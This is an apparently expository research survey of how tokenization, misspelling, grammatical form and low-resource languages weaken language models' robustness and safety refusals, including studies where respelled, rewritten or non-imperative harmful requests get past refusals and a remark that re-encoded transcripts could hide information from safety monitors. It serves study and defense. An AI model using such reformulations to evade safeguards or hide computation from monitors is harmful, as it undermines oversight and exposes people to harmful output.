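To measure the effect on robustness, Steger and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1b on a game of questions about the letters in words. One version of the training text used only canonical tokens, and the others used varied splits sampled with one of four methods, including StochasTok and Uniform-K. StochasTok repeatedly picks a token and replaces it with two smaller ones. It cannot split *revolution* into [re, vol, ution] if neither *revol* nor *volution* is in the vocabulary, because it must first produce one of them. Uniform-K avoids this limit by picking with equal probability from all tokenizations of a text at a given distance from the canonical one.

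The table compares these two methods with canonical fine-tuning. It shows accuracy on canonical questions and how that accuracy changed when the researchers re-split the questions at random.

| Fine-tuning | Extra splits per canonical token | Accuracy, canonical (%) | Change with random splits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 0 | 94.0 | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8 | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8 | −0.5 |
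| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8 | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2 | −0.6 |

With enough variety in training, the drop in accuracy on unusual splits almost disappeared, and ordinary accuracy did not suffer. The test questions contained the same small pieces in every row, so the model already had the information it needed but lacked practice in using those pieces. This is good evidence that training data, and not the cut alone, explains the damage from unusual splits, at least in this model and task.

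Random splits are an easier test than the worst possible ones. When Steger and colleagues searched for splits that would make the model answer wrongly, the model with canonical fine-tuning fell from 94 to 6.1 percent accuracy. The model with Uniform-K fine-tuning fell to 69.6 percent, which is still a large loss.

Varied tokens helped less at other stages. The researchers pretrained a 50-million-parameter model on varied splits and then fine-tuned it on canonical text, which made it only mildly robust. They also put ten re-split example questions in the prompt of a larger Llama model, without training it. On the word game, these examples reduced the drop caused by random splits from 13.6 to 3.3 points. The gains on common benchmarks were smaller, and accuracy on canonical questions in one common-sense test fell from 68.3 to 62.3 percent.

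Steger and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on varied tokenizations in general, but their experiments covered only question answering. The word game may also favour the method, since smaller pieces make letters easier to identify. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* points out that most work on the subject is in English. A safety experiment is still missing that would train refusals on varied splits, test them on new splits, and check that the model doesn't start refusing harmless requests. The *Weird Re-Tokenization* agenda lists a related method, training a model to respond consistently to different splits of the same text, as an open question.

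Varied tokenization also raises a model's loss when the model must predict the varied tokens itself. If all nine tokenizations of *lowest* in the toy vocabulary are equally likely, even a perfect model cannot predict which one comes next, which adds log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, to its loss for that word. Developers could avoid this in fine-tuning by varying only the tokenization of the requests and keeping that of the responses canonical.

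### Non-canonical tokens in a model's own output

Models sometimes write non-canonical tokens without being asked to. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to translate a sentence into German. The model produced the same German sentence once in 26 tokens and once in 28, because it split *südöstlichen* and *Brasilien* differently. A customer paying by the token would have paid 7.7 percent more for the longer version. Chatzi and colleagues also found identical outputs with different token counts in commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

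How often this happens depends on the language, the task and what researchers count. In their work on canonical tokenization, Vieira and colleagues calculated how much better a model would predict text if it could not produce non-canonical sequences. The improvement in bits is −log₂ Z, where Z is the share of freely generated texts that are canonical throughout. The improvement was about 1.5, 0.8 and 1.4 bits for Llama's 1B, 3B and 8B models, which implies that roughly 35, 57 and 38 percent of their freely generated texts are canonical. A commenter on *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* counted individual tokens instead.

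| Measured by | Models and text | What counts as one case | Non-canonical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vieira and colleagues | Llama 1B, 3B and 8B, no task | a whole text | about 65, 43 and 62 |
| Chatzi and colleagues | Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, rephrasing in English | a whole answer | 0.2 and 0.7 |
| Chatzi and colleagues | the same models, rephrasing in Swahili | a whole answer | 10.3 and 18.0 |
| Chatzi and colleagues | the same models, four tasks in German | a whole answer | 6 to 22 and 5 to 29 |
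| Commenter on *Weird Re-Tokenization* | several models | a single token | 0 to 5, and about 0 for English prompts |

Whole texts have higher rates of non-canonical tokenization partly because a single unusual token makes the whole text non-canonical. Chatzi and colleagues proved that, with the three common types of tokenizer, once a sequence becomes non-canonical, it stays that way whatever tokens follow. Unusual splits also tend to recur. In 88 percent of cases where GPT-4o-mini wrote a word in non-canonical tokens in a longer German translation, it used the same tokens for every later occurrence of that word.

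Preliminary experiments in the *Weird Re-Tokenization* agenda suggest that the effect spreads to other words. Each non-canonical token multiplied the odds that the next word would be non-canonical by 1.9 to 3.2. When half the words in a prompt were non-canonical, models produced such tokens 8 to 17 times as often as with a canonical prompt. This is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' observation that models answer re-split prompts in canonical tokens, if the normal rate is very low. According to the agenda, other random changes to a prompt can have similar effects, so the tokens may not be the specific cause.

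The commenter found that larger models produce fewer non-canonical tokens, with a strong trend within model families and a weaker one across them. But the agenda team saw no such decline in its experiments, which included Qwen3-30B. Vieira and colleagues' figures for Llama show no steady trend either.

The commenter and the writers may disagree because the commenter measured single tokens and the writers measured whole generations. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of being non-canonical, independently of the others, a 500-token answer has a 39 percent chance of containing at least one non-canonical token. A larger model with half that rate per token would have the same chance if its answers were twice as long. Researchers could settle this by comparing models on texts of equal length and reporting the rates per token and per generation.

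### Transcripts with positions that never existed

Re-encoding a saved answer can create token positions that never existed in the original run, as in the earlier example of 521 written as three digits. That example comes from a tiny two-layer model that the commenter built to add numbers. The model writes digits in reverse order, so 57 + 68 = 125 becomes 750 + 860 = 521, and it produces the answer one digit at a time. Re-encoding shrinks the whole saved sequence from 13 positions to 7, which makes it look as if the model added the numbers in one step, though it is too small to do so.

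The commenter trained the model to behave this way, so the example shows only that the problem is possible. Current language models did not seem to write non-canonical digits in the commenter's tests, but ordinary words can cause the same mismatch. When the commenter asked Llama-3.2-1B to write *key* and *board* together without a space, it produced [key, board] all eight times it wrote the word, although *keyboard* has its own token. A safety monitor that re-encodes a transcript before applying probes could miss information in the original activations. The agenda's writers know of no evidence that models use non-canonical output to hide computation.

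Developers who train models on the models' own answers have run into this mismatch. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post about software for running language models, describes how a training program can receive different tokens from those the model generated, even though the text is identical. The program would then reward or penalize the model for tokens it didn't generate. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* lists re-encoding text between model calls as one reason the probabilities calculated in training differ from those in the original run.

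The solution is to store the token IDs along with the text. vLLM can now return them for both the prompt and the answer, and Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* recommends training on exactly those tokens. Saving a conversation as a list of messages is not enough, because the software that formats the messages can change the spaces, so that even the text differs from the original. LMSYS (2026) explains that this can happen when a model writes a compact command for a tool and the program later rebuilds it.

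Developers can also prevent the mismatch by blocking every token that would make the output non-canonical. Chatzi and colleagues found that this hardly affected speed or quality. German translations by Llama 8B scored 0.70 with the restriction and 0.72 without it, a difference within the margin of error. But blocking these tokens changes behaviour that a researcher may want to study, and it cannot repair existing transcripts.

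Outsiders often cannot see the original tokens. The services for Gemini, Claude and one of the GPT models that Chatzi and colleagues tested returned the text and the number of tokens, but not the tokens. If the tokenizer is public, a researcher can re-encode the answer and compare the counts. A mismatch shows that the model used a non-canonical tokenization, but the tokens can differ even when the counts match.

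## The same request in altered spelling

A misspelled word has different characters and usually different tokens, so researchers cannot tell from an experiment with misspellings alone which change caused a failure. A misspelling can also lose information. Splitting the same text into different tokens keeps every letter, but a typing error can turn one word into another, and even a careful reader may not be able to tell which word the writer meant.

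People also use unusual spellings in ordinary writing. Dialectal Arabic has no official spelling, and *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) cites a search that found more than 20 spellings of one Egyptian word meaning "he does not say it".

### Typing errors in twelve languages

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that imitates the mistakes people make on the standard keyboard for each of twelve languages. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, leaves one out, or swaps two adjacent letters typed with different hands. Longer words are more likely to get an error. The program leaves numbers alone, so an error cannot change the sums in a maths question.

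To check whether the errors looked real, the researchers showed people 15 sentences with these imitated errors and 15 with random edits. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of the sentences with imitated errors natural, compared with 4.8 of those with random edits. Arabic was the one clear exception, with averages of 6.0 for imitated errors and 6.6 for random edits.

They then tested 18 models from three families on reading comprehension, general knowledge, logical inference, maths and translation. The table shows how much the average score changed when the text contained about one error per ten words. It covers the eight languages with at least three datasets.

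| Language | Gemma (%) | Qwen (%) | OLMo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +2.0 | −5.6 | −3.0 |
| German | −1.5 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| French | −2.8 | −3.3 | −6.3 |
| Greek | +0.2 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
| Russian | −11.9 | −4.7 | −15.8 |
| Arabic | −9.7 | −5.5 | −6.9 |
| Hindi | −9.4 | −10.0 | −8.6 |
| Bengali | −10.6 | −17.5 | −5.9 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models cope best in languages that have plenty of training text and use the Latin alphabet, but the pattern is loose. Russian has plenty of training text, yet performance fell more in Russian than in any other language in two of the model families, while in Qwen it fell less than in English. The averages may also cover different tests for different languages, and errors did far more damage in some tests than in others. Qwen's accuracy in judging whether one sentence follows from another hardly changed at this error rate. Its accuracy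 in maths fell from about 40 to about 27 percent at the highest rate, seven errors for every ten words.

At the highest error rate, Gemma-3-4B solved 38.8 percent of the maths problems with imitated typing errors but only 12.0 percent with random edits. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model did better with the typing errors because it had seen similar ones in its pretraining text. But it solved only 16.4 percent with real changes taken from Wikipedia's edit history, which should have been at least as familiar. Some of those changes replace a word with one that has a different meaning, which may explain the low score. Counting the tokens in each version would show whether the tokenizer also contributed.

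Larger Gemma models lost a smaller share of their scores than smaller ones (3.7 percent against 9.9 percent), but Qwen showed no such trend. Instruction tuning raised scores without making models more tolerant of errors. This seems to conflict with Zheng and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning produces most of a model's robustness to unusual token splits, but their fine-tuning experiments measured whether the answers were fluent, which doesn't show that they were correct.

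The program does not cover Chinese. People usually type Chinese by sound and choose from a list of matching characters, so they can mistype the sound or choose the wrong character. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) examines the errors that arise when people type Japanese with this kind of software.

### Which tokens contribute to a refusal

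In *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) found that some chat models refuse harmful requests less often when the requests are written in informal text that mixes Hindi with English and spells words by sound, even though the models still understand them. They call tokenization the root cause, arguing that respelling splits the words that signal harm into harmless-looking pieces that don't trigger a refusal.

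Their first piece of evidence comes from integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributes to an output. Let F be the model's score for a refusal, x the activation at some position and x′ a neutral starting value. The contribution of the activation's i-th number is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ on the way from x′ to x).

The sum of these contributions is the token's score. Aswal and Jaiswal calculated the scores in Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the embedding layer and at layers 1, 8 and 16. In their English example, the words that named the harm had high scores up to layer 8, and two of them still did at layer 16. The scores were similar when the text mixed Hindi and English but kept these words in standard English spelling. In the respelled version, the pieces of these words had low scores.

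This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers selected prompts that the model usually refused in standard spelling and often answered when respelled. We would expect a weaker contribution to refusal in the respelled versions whatever the cause. In their example, the respelled version also replaces one of the key English words with a Hindi word, so the language changes as well as the spelling.

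The plot of the scores could also hide a contribution that is still there, because it leaves out every token with a score between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose a word contributes 0.5 as a single token and still contributes 0.5 in total when split into five pieces. The pieces then average 0.1 each, and the whole word disappears from the plot. Adding up the scores of a word's pieces would avoid this. The problem should be smaller in the deeper layers, where the model has already combined the word's information at its last piece.

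### The layer where the two versions diverge

To find out whether the model still represents the harm in respelled requests, Aswal and Jaiswal trained a probe at each layer to tell harmful English requests from harmless ones, using activations averaged over all tokens. They then tested the same probes on respelled requests. On English requests, accuracy was about 99 percent at every layer. On respelled requests, it was about 50 percent at the embedding layer, which is no better than guessing. It rose to about 99 percent from layer 7 to layer 17 and was back at about 50 percent from layer 24 onwards.

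The probes succeeded in the middle layers, but they should have failed there too if the tokenizer had hidden the harm from the model. The model seems to have recovered the meaning by layer 7, much as other Llama models assemble words from pieces in their early layers. The two versions diverge about ten layers later, so the failure to refuse looks more like a problem with how the model uses that meaning.

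However, the probes may not have measured harm. They were already 99 percent accurate on English at the embedding layer, before the model had processed anything, so word choice alone could separate the two sets of requests. The late drop is also ambiguous, because a probe scores 50 percent if it puts every respelled request in the same class, which could happen if all their activations shifted in one direction. Late layers prepare the next token, so the shift might only reflect that the model was about to answer in a mixture of Hindi and English. Testing the probes on mixed Hindi-English text in standard spelling would have shown whether spelling was responsible, but the comparison included only English and the respelled text.

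### A repair that leaves the tokenizer unchanged

Aswal and Jaiswal then froze the model up to layer 17 and trained the later layers on pairs of English and respelled requests. They used two losses. The first makes the average activations h̄ of the two versions point the same way at each trained layer:

L_align = average over layers of [1 − cos(h̄_English, h̄_respelled)].

The second makes the model's predictions p for the respelled version match its predictions for the English one:

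L_distill = τ² KL(p_English ‖ p_respelled).

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The constant τ, set to 2, evens out the probabilities so that less likely tokens also count. The table shows the results on 521 respelled requests. An answer is relevant if it addresses the request, and the percentage of relevant answers excludes refusals.

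| Training | Harmful answers (%) | Relevant answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 94 |
| Matching activations only | 40 | 42 |
| Matching predictions only | 19 | 86 |
| Both | 22 | 91 |

Matching the activations restored the probes' accuracy but hardly any refusals, and it made most of the remaining answers go off topic. The probes were therefore detecting a difference that did not determine whether the model refused. Matching the predictions more than halved the harmful answers.

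This repair used the model's own responses to the English requests as targets. Aswal and Jaiswal stress that it needed no examples labelled as refusals, but the model's responses to harmful requests are mostly refusals, so the training gave it practice in refusing respelled text. The repair succeeded without changing the tokenizer or the early layers, so the pieces still carried the information the model needed to refuse.

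### Is tokenization the root cause?

Every experiment changed the letters along with the tokens, and some changed the language too, so none isolated the effect of the tokens. Respelling increased harmful answers in only two of the four text models. The other two already gave many harmful answers to mixed text in standard spelling. After respelling, they gave somewhat fewer, and their answers were less relevant.

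Tokenization probably contributes to the failure, as the results on re-split requests and glitch tokens suggest. A direct test would keep the standard spelling but split each sensitive word into as many tokens as its respelled form has. If refusals fell as much as they do with respelling, the tokens would explain the failure. If the model still refused, the unfamiliar spelling would be the better explanation.

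Aswal and Jaiswal also describe a gap between pretraining and safety training, an explanation separate from tokenization. Safety training uses mostly standard spelling, just as it uses canonical tokens. A model trained this way could fail on respelled requests with any tokenizer. It might also have learned to refuse based on particular words. According to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), safety-trained models tend to associate words such as *kill* with refusal, even in harmless requests. If a model depends on such a word, misspelling it could remove the cue even if the misspelling were a single token.

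### Skills that carry over further than safety

In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's safety carries over to a new form of text as well as its skills do. They taught models an artificial, reversible way of rewriting text, then gave them the same questions in ordinary and rewritten form.

After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini retained most of its ability on rewritten text but was much less likely to refuse harmful requests than on ordinary text. It did about as well on rewritten text as on ordinary text in science questions (90.0 against 89.0 percent) and maths (88.0 against 83.0 percent), and somewhat worse in general knowledge (53.0 against 62.7 percent). Its rate of harmful responses rose from 13.3 percent on ordinary text to 74.3 percent on rewritten text.

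Harmful examples in the training data could explain part of the increase, so Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B without any. It still gave harmful responses to 40.3 percent of rewritten requests, compared with 1.7 percent of ordinary ones. When harmful examples made up a fifth of the training data, the rate for rewritten requests rose to 79.7 percent. The rewriting and the tokenizer were the same in both cases, so the training data caused this rise.

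The effect also appeared without fine-tuning, when models learned the rewriting only from examples in the prompt. Harmful responses rose from 2.3 to 43.0 percent in Gemini 3 Flash and from 0 to 12.0 percent in Claude 4 Sonnet. Li and colleagues think the providers' own filters can limit the effect, as can a model's reasoning about a request before it answers.

Other trained behaviours deteriorated along with refusal. On rewritten questions, GPT-4.1 mini agreed with a user's mistaken view 70.3 percent of the time, up from 56.0 percent. When a question contained too little information for any conclusion, it chose an answer based on a stereotype 28.7 percent of the time, up from 7.3 percent. Gemini 3 Flash showed similar increases. These results support the possibility that an unfamiliar form of text weakens post-trained behaviour in general.

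The experiment cannot rule out a role for the tokenizer, because rewriting a text also changes its tokens. But the models could still answer the questions, so a tokenization explanation would have to account for why the new tokens interfere so much more with refusal than with arithmetic. A simpler explanation is that the models learned to do tasks in the new form but were never taught to refuse in it. Adding refusals in rewritten form to the training data would help test this. The numbers are approximate, since each test used only 100 questions. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, also lost nearly all its skill in maths on rewritten text.

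### Refusal depends on grammar too

Safety training can fail to carry over to a rephrased request even when every word is spelled normally. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests written as commands (the imperative) and had a language model rephrase each one in seven other grammatical forms, such as statements and questions. They gave each version to 16 models ten times and counted a failure if at least one response was harmful. In every model, the least safe form failed more often than the imperative, by 15 to 71 percentage points.

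Probes trained only on imperatives distinguished harmful from harmless requests with about 70 percent accuracy, whatever the grammar. The probes are not very accurate, but their similar accuracy across forms suggests that the models represent harm equally well in all of them.

Klerings and colleagues then used an SAE to look for the cause in Gemma-2-2B and found a feature whose label describes imperative verbs and commands. When they strengthened it, the model refused every harmful request in the other forms that it had previously answered. Strengthening random features led to refusal in only 18 percent of cases. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse about half of the sensitive but harmless requests it had previously answered. Weakening the feature had less effect, and the model then gave harmful answers to only 8 of the 100 harmful imperatives.

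Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on both harm and whether the text is phrased as a command. However, the feature's label was generated automatically, and like many of the supposed reasoning features, it might respond mainly to particular words, such as *write*, rather than to grammar. Inserting those words into statements would test this.

The likely source is the training data. In three public collections of post-training data, between 59 and 87 percent of the English requests ended in an imperative, depending on the collection and the stage of training. To test this explanation, Klerings and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B three times, changing only the safety examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts.

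| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Imperative safety examples | Varied safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Six other forms | 68 to 90 | 38 to 85 | 8 to 13 |

The tokenizer and the test requests were the same in all three runs, so the safety examples must explain the differences. With imperative examples alone, the model learned to refuse commands perfectly but failed on up to 85 percent of requests in other forms. This is the clearest evidence that safety training can cover too few forms of input, whatever the tokenizer, but it doesn't show how much of the failure on misspelled requests has the same cause.

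### Training on more kinds of text

In this experiment, varied safety data reduced the failure rate in the worst case from 85 to 8 percent but raised the rate for imperatives from 0 to 23 percent. Klerings and colleagues suggest that imperative failures rose because the varied set contained fewer imperative refusals, while most of the harmless training requests were still imperatives. Adding new forms without removing the old ones might avoid this problem. Scores on four tests of general ability hardly changed. The researchers don't consider varied data a complete solution, since no dataset can cover every form. They suggest teaching safety earlier in training or restricting which internal signals can influence refusal.

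More safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) therefore recommends measuring two rates:

B = P(refusal | harmless request)

H = P(refusal | harmful request)

A model that refuses everything has a perfect H of 1, but it is useless because its B is also 1. Arabic shows why developers need to check both rates on many kinds of text. People write Arabic in its standard form, in regional dialects and in Latin letters, with frequent errors, and many harmless questions about news, medicine or law share words with harmful ones.

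*Jais 3* (2026), a family of open Arabic models, was trained directly on misspelled text. Native speakers had found that an earlier Jais model usually handled misspelled questions correctly but failed when the error produced another real word. In a question about the physical benefits of fasting, changing one letter turned *fasting* into *the hunter*, and the model described the benefits of hunting. A different split into tokens could not have prevented this, because the text contained the wrong word and the intended meaning had to be inferred from the rest of the sentence.

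For the new models, native speakers wrote 1,392 questions with misspellings, mixed dialects, words run together, false premises or moral dilemmas. Another language model wrote variants and answered them, and three more models checked whether each answer addressed the intended question. This left 5,131 examples, which made up 0.007 percent of the fine-tuning tokens. The developers checked 100 of them by hand and found 97 correct.

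The developers also made 20,000 examples with misspellings that have several plausible corrections. *Duba*, for instance, could be a mistake for Dubai or the name of a Saudi city. Such examples teach a model to ask the user when a wrong guess could mislead. The developers left these examples out of the final training because the model no longer had this weakness.

Both sets teach a model to understand misspelled questions but not to refuse harmful ones, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that better understanding alone would not restore refusals. The safety data for *Jais 3* provides a template for teaching refusals. The developers took 1,761 requests on religious and regional topics that an earlier model had handled badly, and generated twelve variants of each. Some were harmful requests in new wording, which the model should refuse, and others were harmless questions on the same topic,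 which it should answer. Developers could pair harmful and harmless misspelled requests in the same way, and leave some kinds of misspelling out of training to test whether the model has learned more than the particular spellings it saw.

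## The same request in another language

When a model receives a misspelled English request, it can still use what it learned from a huge amount of English text. It has learned from far less text in Yoruba or Burmese, and the tokenizer usually splits words in those languages into more pieces. Models also refuse harmful requests less reliably in such languages, and researchers disagree about how much the tokenizer contributes to this.

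### The vocabulary as a budget

A tokenizer's vocabulary has a fixed size, so entries for one language leave fewer for the others. The tokenizer in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) has 200,019 entries, and at first it needed more tokens than GPT-4o's in 44 languages. Its developers rebuilt it with three times as much text in those languages and twice as much of some kinds of code. The new version overtook GPT-4o's in 33 of the 44 languages but fell behind in eight others, including Greek, Korean and Polish.

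*The African Language Tax* (2026) measured fragmentation on the same sentences in 21 languages. The table gives tokens per word for six of the paper's eleven tokenizers.

| Language | BLOOM | OpenAI o200k | Gemma 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen 3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| French | 1.29 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| Hausa | 1.91 | 1.65 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 2.12 | 2.07 |
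| Yoruba | 1.69 | 2.26 | 2.55 | 2.64 | 2.93 | 3.00 |

Fragmentation depends on the tokenizer as well as the language. English takes about the same number of tokens across tokenizers, but Yoruba takes nearly twice as many with DeepSeek's tokenizer as with BLOOM's.

Text in other scripts can require even more tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer uses an average of 7.5 tokens per Hindi word, according to *Tokka-Bench* (2026). Newer tokenizers use fewer, but the improvement varies. Across 25 languages of India, the median number of tokens is 0.90 times GPT-4o's for Gemma 3 and 1.62 times for Llama 3. A tokenizer can also be inefficient for a language with plenty of available text. In *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), Claude's tokenizer used 92 percent more tokens than the median model for German, but only 11 percent more for Bulgarian.

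Fewer tokens do not guarantee a better model. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) trained three models on Nepali in Latin letters. Gemma's tokenizer used the fewest tokens per word (2.72, against 2.94 for Llama's), yet Gemma predicted the text worst and Llama predicted it best. The models differ in more than their tokenizers, and the difference in tokens per word is small, so this is weak evidence against a general link between fewer tokens and better prediction.

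### Unusual splits in 27 languages

Instruction-tuned models cope fairly well with unusual splits of English text. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi tested whether this is also true of other languages. They gave three models questions from six benchmarks in 27 languages, with the text split into canonical tokens, at random, and into single characters. The table shows each model's average score with canonical tokens and how much of it the model lost with the other two splits.

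| Model | Canonical score (%) | Relative loss, random split (%) | Relative loss, characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 23.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9 | 20.9 |

Longer inputs do not explain most of the loss. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated a test of science questions using only splits with at most 5 percent more tokens than the canonical one. Accuracy still fell from 78.9 to 71.1 percent in Hungarian and from 66.9 to 62.5 percent in Hindi. In English it hardly changed (88.0 to 87.9 percent), and in French it rose slightly.

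They conclude that models are more sensitive to new splits in heavily fragmented languages, but their regression supports only a narrower claim, because it compares questions within a language, not languages with each other. It predicts whether a model answers a re-split question correctly from whether the model answered the canonical version correctly and how many tokens per word that version had. For English, the coefficient for tokens per word was −1.11, so each extra token per word lowers the predicted odds of a correct answer by about two thirds. The coefficient was −0.97 for Chinese, but only −0.14 for Basque and −0.15 for Italian, and no other languages were reported. More fragmented questions may also contain rarer words, which could explain part of the effect.

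Comparisons between languages can mislead because a tokenizer may already split some languages almost into single characters. Qwen's tokenizer does this to Bengali, Tamil and seven others, so Ghosh and Jyothi left them out of the main results. A typical Bengali sentence has a few thousand possible tokenizations with Qwen's vocabulary and about 10⁶⁴ with Gemma's. Random splits lowered accuracy in Bengali from 57.7 to 52.6 percent in Qwen and from 65.6 to 53.8 percent in Gemma. Qwen looks more robust partly because its normal Bengali tokens are already almost as short as they can be.

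Splitting the same text into different tokens also changes the models' internal representations. Ghosh and Jyothi took the final-layer activation at a sentence's last token and searched for the sentence in another language with the most similar activation. For all three models, this search found the correct translation more often with canonical tokens than with random splits or single characters. Changing the split affected Thai the most.

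Ghosh and Jyothi also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions and tested it in every language. Training on 30 varied tokenizations of each question raised average accuracy from 78.3 to 81.8 percent on canonical text and from 71.8 to 74.8 percent on random splits. English training helped other languages, but it did not make the model more robust in relative terms, because random splits still lowered its score by 8.6 percent, compared with 8.5 percent before. Training on 30 identical canonical copies achieved most of the same gain, reaching 81.2 and 73.7 percent. In Steger and colleagues' word game, by contrast, training on varied tokenizations nearly eliminated the loss. Ghosh and Jyothi trained only a small set of added weights at a low learning rate, which may have been too little to change how the model processes unfamiliar tokens.

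### Refusals in 23 languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured how often three models refuse the same requests in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. High-resource languages have more than 1 percent, medium-resource languages 0.1 to 1 percent, and low-resource languages less. The low-resource languages are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. For each language, the test had 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests, most of them machine-translated.

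| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource (%) | Harmful refused, medium-resource (%) | Harmful refused, low-resource (%) | Harmless refused, low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal. It agreed with people on 92.5 percent of 600 responses in low-resource languages. It overcounted refusals more often than it undercounted them, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat lower.

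Aziz and colleagues did not measure how useful the answers were. On a multilingual version of MMLU, where guessing gives about 25 percent, Qwen scored 26 to 28 percent in the four low-resource languages tested, and Llama scored 25 to 35 percent. The test's format may explain some of these low scores, but Qwen probably couldn't have given much useful help with a harmful request in Amharic. Some of its failures to refuse may therefore reflect a poor understanding of the language in general.

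### The harmfulness direction

To find out whether the models recognize harm in these languages, Aziz and colleagues used a direction in the residual stream. Let h(x) be the activation at the last token of prompt x in a chosen layer, μ_H the average activation for harmful prompts and μ_N the average for harmless ones. The harmfulness direction is

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖,

and a prompt's harmfulness score is

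s(x) = h(x) · v.

The score increases as an activation moves further towards the harmful side. Aziz and colleagues calculated one direction per model from the ten high-resource languages together. Removing this direction from the residual stream in a middle layer reduced refusals in these languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15 percent in the other two models, so refusal depends on the direction.

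They then used the same direction to score prompts in the other languages. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, compared with 0.5 for guessing, even in some where the model refused less than a quarter of the harmful requests.

However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores. Suppose a model refuses when the score is above 5, and harmless English prompts score around 2 while harmful ones score around 7. If the same prompts in Amharic score around 0 and 4, the direction still separates them, but the model answers both. Similarly, in the earlier example, a new tokenization weakened a signal of harm just enough to prevent a refusal. When Aziz and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to the activations, refusals in low-resource languages increased, though they had to add more of it than in high-resource languages.

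### Recalibrating the signal

These results suggest that a developer could improve refusals without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues replaced the single direction with ten related ones and trained a simple classifier on the resulting scores. They set its threshold using examples from high-resource languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. If the classifier labelled a prompt harmful, they added the harmfulness direction while the model wrote its answer; otherwise, they removed it.

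Across the low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8 to 12.7 percent. With an earlier steering method, adapted to the same data, the rates were 51.9 and 18.3 percent. With the paper's own method but no examples in the target language, they were 54.5 and 10.1 percent, but this version made Llama worse than before.

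The method also worked on harmful prompts that native speakers had written or edited in Indonesian and three related regional languages. Refusal rates rose from 6.0 to 68.1 percent in Qwen and from 14.9 to 88.7 percent in Gemma, so the result probably doesn't depend on machine translation.

The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in 94 percent of them. In Qwen, it had detected the harm in 68 percent of them, but the model still did not refuse after the direction was added. For Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6 percent of harmful requests, but Qwen refused only 31.5 percent with the help of a correct flag, so a low score cannot fully explain the failures.

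### Does the signal carry over at all?

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about four African languages: Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated the difference r between average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, once in English and once in each African language. They then measured how much of the English difference the other language retains:

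retained = 100 × (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English).

If the two differences are identical, the result is 100 percent. In layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the result was between −8 and 9 percent for every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, which retained 27 percent.

Oppong and colleagues found negative shares for Amharic in Llama and Qwen, meaning that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. This conflicts with Aziz and colleagues' finding of good separation in every language. A small positive share is compatible with that finding, because even a short distance can separate two groups whose scores vary little. The studies used different prompts and examined different layers (16 and 10 for Llama), and one took its direction from English alone while the other used ten languages. Using both measures on the same prompts in every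 layer would show which of these differences matters.

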